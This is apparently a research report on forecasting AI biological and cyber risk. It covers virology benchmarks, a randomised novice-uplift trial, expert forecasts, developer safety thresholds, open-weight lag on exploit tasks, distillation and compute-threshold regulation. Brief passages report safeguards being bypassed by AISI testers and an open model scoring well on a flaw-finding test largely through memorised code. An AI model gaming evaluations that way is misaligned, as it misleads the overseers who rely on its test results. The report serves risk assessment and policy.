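The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, that cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. Human experts averaged 48% in chemistry. For biology, the institute gives their average as 38% in one place and 40–50% in another. A model first beat the biology experts in 2024. Later models have far surpassed them, and performance in chemistry is catching up fast. But the "PhD-level" experts also included professionals with experience the institute considered equivalent, such as four years in biosecurity policy, and some of them may have spent little time in a laboratory.

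The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to practical work. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that the non-profit built it because exam-style questions mostly measure recall, while laboratory work depends on interpreting ambiguous results and deciding what to do next. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by May 2026, far above the 22% average of individual experts and about level with teams of top virologists. SecureBio has also tested a pre-release model that outperformed every other model it had tested.

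Scores on this test are not always comparable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results only for questions without images, which excludes 172 of the 279 questions in the version it describes. Working out why an experiment failed often involves interpreting an image, so a text-only score omits some of the skill SecureBio wanted to measure. The Beam developers also caution that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

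Forecasters rely on such tests anyway, because few other measures have a long record. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks are the only biological evaluations that anyone can easily compare across companies and over time. Scores on hazardous-knowledge questions have risen closely with general capability, so forecasters can project them from compute, but someone still has to establish what a higher score lets a person do.

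### A randomised trial in a laboratory

The non-profit Active Site made the largest attempt to establish this, in an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes how researchers randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group could use the internet with all AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

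Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which of the available materials they needed. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance. It was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

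| Measure | With models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. The core tasks showed no sign of a benefit. The cell culture result for regular attenders is suggestive but not conclusive. Its P value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is one of several comparisons and excludes people who dropped out after the groups were formed.

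Other results also suggested a modest benefit. People with AI models completed the cell culture task about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial because so few people had finished. They estimated that access to an AI model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small harm and a large benefit.

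With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate on the core tasks from 6.6% to about 12%. To detect that effect 80% of the time, researchers would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

The trial is good evidence against very large uplift for untrained people using mid-2025 models. It is much weaker evidence about trained users or scientists, and it tested separate skills, not a complete project. Participants had a stocked laboratory, which someone acting alone would first have to acquire. But they could not study outside the sessions, and their only training with the models was a four-hour introduction, limits that a determined person would not face.

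### Why high scores brought so little uplift

Models can help novices a great deal with biology work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology questions and problems. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

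Even there, people got less out of the models than they could have. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often did better than novices who used them. Novices with models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test. That was higher than the experts' score but about half what the latest models score alone, though the study used older models.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices struggle partly because they don't know what to ask. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice may not know which facts are relevant, recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph is often the easiest way to show a model what has gone wrong. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at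 cell culture.

Hands-on skill is the other common explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Biologists call this kind of know-how tacit knowledge, and many people regard it as a natural barrier to misuse.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the idea of a tacit knowledge barrier groups together skills of very different difficulty. Learning to diagnose an undocumented failure can take years, but beginners can learn basic manual techniques in weeks, as thousands of secondary-school and university students do every year. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse mainly require these basic skills. The trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which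 specialists had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. However, very few people in either group completed all three core tasks.

A reanalysis from SecureBio and RAND suggests that bad advice, as well as poor manual skill, held participants back. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to examine a planning step in the cloning task that could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but many of those 56 had requested several options, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones.

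| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right components | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the people with a correct plan, 12 of 56 (21%) succeeded by the original count and 12 of 29 (41%) by the new one, so the practical work was less of an obstacle than it had seemed. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

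This matters for a forecast because more compute should affect the two obstacles differently. A stronger model gives better advice, but it can do less about poor laboratory technique. Suppose a newer model had given all 60 people who requested materials a correct plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. That is probably too high, since the people who found the right plan with a weak model may also have been better in the laboratory, but it gives a rough idea of how far better advice could raise the success rate before practical skill became the limit.

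Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift.

### Trials that are out of date when they appear

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, notes in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Publication took another six months. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks of the trial, and the record on Epoch AI's general index is now 24 points above GPT-5's score. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, a developer with unchanged methods would need nearly 400 times the compute to gain 24 points.

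Companies can't wait for such a trial before each release, because they typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and Active Site needed four people for more than a year. For a while, companies could rule out serious risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology tests. They can no longer do so because models now beat the experts on most of these tests, but a high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous either.

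Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model between trials. The cost seems manageable. Active Site spent $1.9 million on its trial, compared with estimates of $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. However, there is a shortage of people who can run such trials.

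The proposal works only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after a trial finds more uplift than expected, so it does not work for open-weight models.

Forecasters have to rely partly on trends in the meantime, but a single trial gives only one point on the curve that relates test scores to uplift. They can project next year's virology score and still not know whether ten more points would help 1% or 20% more novices complete the core tasks. Researchers could find out by giving separate groups in the same trial an old model, a recent one and the newest. Each extra group would require more participants, but the researchers would learn how uplift changes with capability without waiting years for repeat trials.

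Righetti also warns that trials may understate what a model can do in practice, because people take time to learn to use it and other companies take months to build useful tools around it. Trials may also overstate what it can do, and nobody yet knows which error is larger.

### What experts predicted

Where trials are missing, researchers ask people to estimate the risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The respondents estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities would change that chance.

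*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the median expert's estimate as 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models had reached any of several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most experts expected models to match such a team only after 2030, but testing by the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done so in April 2025.

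The experts' forecasts of a test score were therefore off by at least five years, and their forecasts of what people would do with models erred in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial before they were known. Thirty of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

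| Median forecast of success on all core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, although the groups are small and the differences between them are not statistically significant. Virologists seem to have badly overestimated how much an untrained person can do in eight weeks. They seem to have judged uplift better, since their two medians imply that models raise success by a factor of 1.3, close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for a typical task. The medians for the whole panel imply a factor of more than two.

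After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates cover accidents as well as attacks, and an outbreak also counts as large if it causes $1 trillion in damage.

The 0.3% is odd given the earlier survey. By the time Parry and colleagues asked, models had apparently met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%, yet the new panel's median was no higher than the old panel's baseline. The comparison is loose because the panels were different and answered slightly different questions. Still, it suggests caution with conditional forecasts, since people may change their estimates much less after an event than a panel said they should.

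The forecasters also estimated that if Active Site repeated the trial, novices with models would have a success rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those estimates look low given the reanalysis of the transcripts, which found that newer models had already stopped making some of the serious mistakes. If a new trial found 25% success with models and 5% without, the panel's median estimate of outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

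*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates how much risk a given uplift would create, using a model built on historical cases and expert estimates. If AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also produced significant results in a study of operational planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, all with high uncertainty.

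The Active Site trial can't quite exclude an effect of that size. For the core tasks, the 95% interval extends to a success rate 2.62 times that of the internet-only group. Multiplying 6.6% by 2.62 gives about 17%, a rise of nearly 11 points. The real figure for a full synthesis should be lower, because a full synthesis is harder than the core tasks. Even so, the calculation shows that a result of "no significant difference" can give little reassurance when the harm is rare and enormous.

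### Anthropic's two thresholds

Developers have to decide on safeguards despite the gaps in this evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

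In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. In November, it concluded that the stronger Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2.

The CB-1 judgement is compatible with a trial in which novices gained nothing measurable on the core tasks, because the trial tested models that were more than a year older and because a company that waits for proof of uplift will add its safeguards too late. Anthropic has responded by releasing one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Uplift for the general public therefore depends on how well the safeguards hold as well as on the biological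 knowledge in the model. The AI Security Institute has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, although its experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse as they did for another model released six months earlier.

CB-2 needs different evidence because it concerns what a model adds to the work of specialists. Righetti points out that trials with expert teams are much harder to run than trials with novices, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research has no agreed definition. Anthropic instead uses its tests with expert teams to estimate how much time a model saves. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports estimates of 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

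Time saved is a continuous measure, so it can reveal progress long before a model crosses the threshold. But nobody has shown how many days saved would equal replacing a rare expert. A team that works faster may still depend on one member for the crucial idea, and if a model began to supply that idea, the change could be abrupt. Epoch AI has a related complaint that developers publish too little about their non-benchmark evaluations for outsiders to tell what the results mean.

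Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each major model release, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but doubts that this way of testing would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. GPT-6 Astra's sudden success on the Zero Energy cyber range, which AISI had not expected in 2026, partly supports this doubt. AISI at least had a cyber test that could detect the jump on the day it received the model. A comparable test for inventing new biological weapons would be dangerous to build and perhaps impossible to score, so a forecaster should allow for models crossing CB-2 some time before anyone can demonstrate it.

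## Observations of how fast capability becomes cheap to reproduce

A company that judges a model dangerous can restrict access to it, as Anthropic has done with Mythos. The restriction protects the public only until another developer trains a model with the same capability and makes it available to everyone. Forecasters can estimate how long that will take from how fast training gets cheaper, or observe it by checking how long open-weight models take to match the scores of older closed models.

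### Two effects of cheaper training

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) defines compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets from a given amount of spending on training compute. It rises when chips perform more operations per dollar and when better methods need fewer operations. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

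As training becomes more efficient, more actors can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and every actor gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect). Because the two happen together, cheaper training spreads old capabilities without necessarily shrinking the leaders' advantage. By the time a smaller company can train a model with some dangerous capability, the largest investors may already have found a more dangerous one. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval before others can reproduce a capability the "critical period" and urge governments and leading companies to use it to prepare defences.

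The model assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, and that actors use only models they have trained themselves. The first two assumptions understate the leaders' advantage, since the largest investors have raised their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret. The third understates diffusion because it leaves out open-weight models.

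Specialised models may have no critical period. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. Many laboratories could afford that much compute from the start.

### Slipping under a fixed threshold

If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will take 10^25 FLOP after log 10 / log r years.

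| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough | Years until the cost falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Threefold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.1 |

The last column also accounts for cheaper hardware, assuming that operations per dollar double about every two years, the rate Pilz and colleagues cite. A capability therefore becomes affordable sooner than operation counts alone would imply.

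After 3.3, 2.1 or 1.3 years, a threshold fixed at 10^25 FLOP would therefore no longer cover everyone who reproduced the capability. The best model that a developer can train below the threshold also keeps improving. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods add about seven points a year to a model's score on Epoch AI's general index at constant compute. At that rate, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP two years from now would score about 14 points higher than one trained with the same compute today.

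### Small models with old scores

Outsiders often don't know a model's training compute, but they do know the size of any open model. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) used size to study more than 5,000 open models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. Puri averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. For each date, Puri took the models above a given average and recorded the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average of 35%, this size shrank about tenfold in a year. It also fell substantially at the four other levels tested, from 30% to 50%.

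Puri warns that some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks, which would raise scores without adding much capability. The choice of statistic could also exaggerate the trend. If hobbyists upload hundreds of small models tuned for the leaderboard, the lower quarter shifts towards small sizes even if nobody has found a better way to train. The best average on the leaderboard was only 52%, so the finding concerns fairly modest capabilities.

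The tenfold figure also can't serve as r in the formula above, because a model with a tenth of the parameters doesn't necessarily take a tenth of the training compute. Developers often train small models on far more text per parameter, using more compute in training to get a model that needs less compute to run.

A model's size determines who can run it. Puri uses "model compression" to mean the spread of capabilities to models that need little compute, though the term usually means shrinking one trained model, for example by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Puri simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns on the scale of historical cases, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten older Nvidia V100 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could have supplied enough compute for even the upper estimates. Ordinary work such as predicting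 protein structures took more compute than any of the campaigns, so compute limits strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much legitimate work. However, the simulations measure only how much text, audio and imagery a campaign needs, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough to make a campaign succeed.

### How far open-weight models trail

Testers measure the lag between open and closed models by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this with 70 short cyber tasks, allowing five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3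 Codex, both released in February. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

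Estimates from other tests are similar. The Decoder reports that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months in the Lyptus study of time horizons. The doubling time since 2024 in that study also happens to be 5.7 months, so the best open model at any time has about half the time horizon of the best closed one. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, scores where the closed frontier stood 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index.

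A lag of roughly half a year between closed and open models seems well supported. The evidence that the lag is narrowing is weaker, because AISI's recent figure comes from two open models and there are few closed models to compare them with. If GLM-5.2 had done slightly worse on the short tasks, its nearest match would have been Opus 4.5, and the lag would have been seven months instead of four. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it may have overestimated the lag.

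AISI also cautioned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The first test came in July with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and the American government's AI testing centre, found the model well behind the frontier.

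| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws for which the model gained full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working exploits. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. No open model had completed it in AISI's earlier tests.

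GLM-5.3 came out about a month after Kimi K3 and did much better. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits on its own, an ability Anthropic first announced with Mythos Preview. According to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On this test, GLM-5.3 lagged Mythos Preview by between four and five months, less than Barry's estimate for the same model on a wider set of tests.

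Memorisation may have inflated some scores. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs for the model to find. Code memorised from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorisation probably distorts the lag between open and closed models less than the scores themselves.

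Open models are also cheap to use. On tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task at advertised prices, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 against real browsers in an offline environment. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model compromised all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of compute each. Bogaart and colleagues call the result evidence that advanced cyber capabilities are spreading. The $1,000 is the cost of compromising one more version after set-up. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, or over $16,000 per version, though an attacker could spread the set-up cost over many targets. They spent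 about as much on Chrome without success, so the $1,000 figure does not apply to browsers in general.

### Why the lag is so short

The observed lag between American and Chinese models on cyber tasks is about half a year, and falling compute requirements alone would probably produce a longer one. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If the largest Chinese training runs are smaller in the same proportion, Chinese developers would need 1.8 years to match an American model when compute requirements fall threefold a year, and 1.1 years when they fall sixfold.

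Some of the difference may come from comparing national totals, which don't show the size of any one training run. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or concentrate the chips they have on fewer models. Another possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher.

A distilled model is more capable than a forecaster would predict from its training compute. Suppose a developer trains a student with 8 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of a teacher's answers. At six operations per parameter per token, this adds about 5 × 10^20 FLOP to the student's training compute. If the teacher has 100 billion active parameters, generating the answers takes another 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The total is about 1/40,000 of the 10^26 FLOP that the teacher's training might have taken. A forecaster who plots capability against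 training compute would find the student far above the trend line and might wrongly attribute the gap to an algorithmic advance.

Outsiders can rarely prove that a developer has distilled a rival's model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

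The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's test results fit the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a collection of Fable's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming and very few exploits. A model trained on those answers could match the leading models on general benchmarks and still trail badly on ExploitBench. This explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may instead not have trained Kimi K3 to write exploits, much as Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5 on offensive tasks.

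Distillation explains Zhipu's models less well. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a post on a security blog, reports that GLM-5.1 outperformed Opus 4.6, the model others allege it was distilled from, on ten scenarios based on flaws the testers had found themselves. GLM-5.3 then nearly equalled Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Anthropic had let only selected organisations use Mythos Preview, so Zhipu is unlikely to have collected many of its exploits to train on and probably developed much of the skill in other ways.

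Why followers catch up matters most if the leading developers slow down. During a pause at the frontier, a follower that relies on its own training would keep catching up, while one that relies on distilling the leaders' models would soon run out of better answers to learn from. The follower that relies on distillation would also fall behind if the leaders kept their best models private.

### When the gap closes and when it persists

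Lag in months is one way to describe the gap between rich and poor developers, and the difference in performance is another. Fogelson and colleagues found that whether the performance gap closes in the long run depends on the units used to measure performance.

They compare a large spender, which increases its investment in compute exponentially, with a small one whose budget stays constant. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the effective compute of both grows, by a factor of b each year for the large spender and a smaller factor a for the small one. If both start from C₀ and P(C) is the performance that effective compute C buys, the gap after t years is

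P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀).

Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero as t grows, for any starting point and any b > a > 1, and "mighty" if it doesn't. They assume P never falls as compute rises, because a developer whose new model is worse can go back to the old one.

Every metric with an upper limit is meek. Both spenders approach the same limit, and the large one can't go beyond it. An unbounded metric is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute:

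P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞.

The proof also requires P to grow fairly regularly, meaning that its slope against log log C must eventually stop switching between rising and falling.

The double logarithm marks the boundary because it turns different growth rates into a constant difference. Suppose a is 6, for sixfold algorithmic progress alone, and b is 24, for the same progress combined with fourfold growth in training compute. The natural logarithm of effective compute then rises by 1.8 a year for the small spender and 3.2 for the large one, so the ratio between their logarithms approaches about 1.8. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a fixed gap of about 0.57. Few practical metrics grow as slowly as log log C, which rises by only 0.69 when compute goes from 10^25 to 10^50 FLOP.

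Success rates and time horizons show the contrast most clearly because testers derive both from the same results. Suppose two developers start with models with a 50% time horizon of one hour. The large spender's horizon quadruples each year, and the small spender's doubles. The simplified success formula from METR's data, h / (h + t), where h is the horizon and t is now the length of a task, gives the following success rates on one-hour tasks.

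| Year | Horizon, large spender | Horizon, small spender | Success on one-hour tasks, large | Success on one-hour tasks, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 80% | 67% |
| 2 | 16 hours | 4 hours | 94% | 80% |
| 3 | 64 hours | 8 hours | 98% | 89% |
| 5 | 1,024 hours | 32 hours | 99.9% | 97% |

The gap in success rates widens to 14 percentage points in the second year, then shrinks to three by the fifth. Over the same period, the gap in time horizons grows from zero to nearly a thousand hours.

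Even the success rates can support the opposite conclusion. If a job consists of 100 one-hour tasks that must all succeed, the large spender's model would complete it about 91% of the time in year five and the small spender's about 5% of the time. Fogelson and colleagues make the same point about reliability, noting that the failure rate can't fall below zero but the number of nines in a success rate, such as 99.9% or 99.99%, has no upper limit.

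A forecaster therefore has to decide which measure tracks the harm. In chess, stronger engines keep beating weaker ones, but a cheap smartphone can already defeat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a better engine. Similarly, for some dangerous capabilities, most of the harm is possible once a model is good enough for the task. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of reproducing a software vulnerability and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon. Even small developers will eventually have models that can do these tasks, so a forecaster should expect every group of actors to gain the capability and estimate a date for each.

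Other harms depend on how the attacker's capabilities compare with the defender's. The number of targets an attacker can hit, the speed of an attack and the ability to adapt to active defenders have no obvious upper limit, so the largest spenders may keep their advantage. This helps if they use it for defence. For example, a company with early access to the best model can find and fix its own security flaws before attackers get a comparable one. A lead may help less in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a weaker one.

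These theorems describe the very long run, and a gap can widen for years before it closes. They also assume that small developers eventually benefit from better methods. If leading companies keep their methods secret, small developers' effective compute grows more slowly and convergence takes longer.

With a at 6 and b at 24, the small spender in this model would fall about five months further behind every year. The leading open-weight developers have not followed this pattern. Their cyber lag has stayed near half a year and may have narrowed, so they must be expanding their own compute, distilling, or gaining efficiency faster than the leaders. A forecast of who will hold a capability should therefore treat them separately from actors who train on a small fixed budget. For most harmful uses, the important date is when open-weight developers release a model with the capability, since anyone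 with suitable hardware can then run it.

### Counting the models above a threshold

Growth in the number of powerful models also determines how much work a compute threshold creates for a regulator. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that by the end of 2028 there will be 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90% intervals). In April 2025, Kumar and Manning made this forecast by projecting that the world's total compute for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 30–40% of it to training models for release and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Under those proportions, models within a factor of ten of the largest run use about 90% of the training compute.

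Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead based its projection on investment in the largest training run and the number of notable models per year. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure would be 61 if investment stalled and 528 in a boom. The projection counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training, although a law might count them as two.

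Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and all the actual counts fell within its 90% intervals. This only mildly supports the method, because the intervals were wide and the method used data from the same years.

The forecasts are hard to check against 2026 data because the available counts conflict. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 45 models above 10^25 FLOP and seven above 10^26. Epoch AI's count from May 2026, as CSIS cites it, was only about 18 and three. But Kumar and Manning cite an Epoch AI count of about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and the number of models ever trained above a threshold can't fall. The two counts must use different criteria, so the low 2026 figure doesn't establish that growth was slower than forecast.

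A regulator could keep its workload steady by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning project that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals that range from 6 to 35. The drawback is that this threshold rises while the compute needed for any given capability falls. If the largest run grows fourfold a year and the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r a year, a capability that first appears in the largest run can be reproduced below the threshold after log 10 / log(4r) years.

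| Yearly fall in compute needed | Months covered by a threshold fixed at a tenth of today's largest run | Months covered by a threshold that stays at a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 40 | 13 |
| Threefold | 25 | 11 |
| Sixfold | 15 | 9 |

A relative threshold therefore suits a regulator who wants to examine each new capability when it first appears. It would usually also cover the first open-weight model to match that capability, since the cyber lag of 4 to 7 months is shorter than any period in the last column. Models from developers who match it a year or two later would mostly fall below the threshold. A distilled model could fall below either threshold at release, because its compute total excludes the compute used to train its teacher.

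## Audits of the measurements behind the forecasts

Forecasting capability from compute requires a record of both for the same models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to assemble one from public sources to forecast AI milestones, but found too little overlap to do so without strong assumptions. Costa instead audited the record for 62 models, with evidence up to 12 August 2026.

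| | Models | With a compute estimate | With a METR time horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Estimates are missing for every closed model from 2026 in the sample, so the gaps are not random, and any curve relating compute to time horizon stops before the newest models.

A wrong compute figure also distorts the forecast more here than in the earlier calculation of dates, because it changes the slope of the curve. Suppose a new model has 60 times the time horizon of an older one, and an outsider believes it took ten times the compute. If that relation continued, another hundredfold increase in compute would lengthen the horizon 3,600-fold. If the new model actually took 30 times the compute, the same increase would lengthen it only about 255-fold. Because the curve is fitted to only seven models, one such error can largely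 determine the forecast.

The easiest remedy is to test more open-weight models. If METR ran its tasks on all 35, the number of models with both METR results and compute figures would rise from seven to 42 without any new disclosure by companies. Whitfill and colleagues did something similar with two open families. But open-weight models trail the frontier, so forecasters would still need compute estimates for closed models, given as ranges where the exact figure is unknown.

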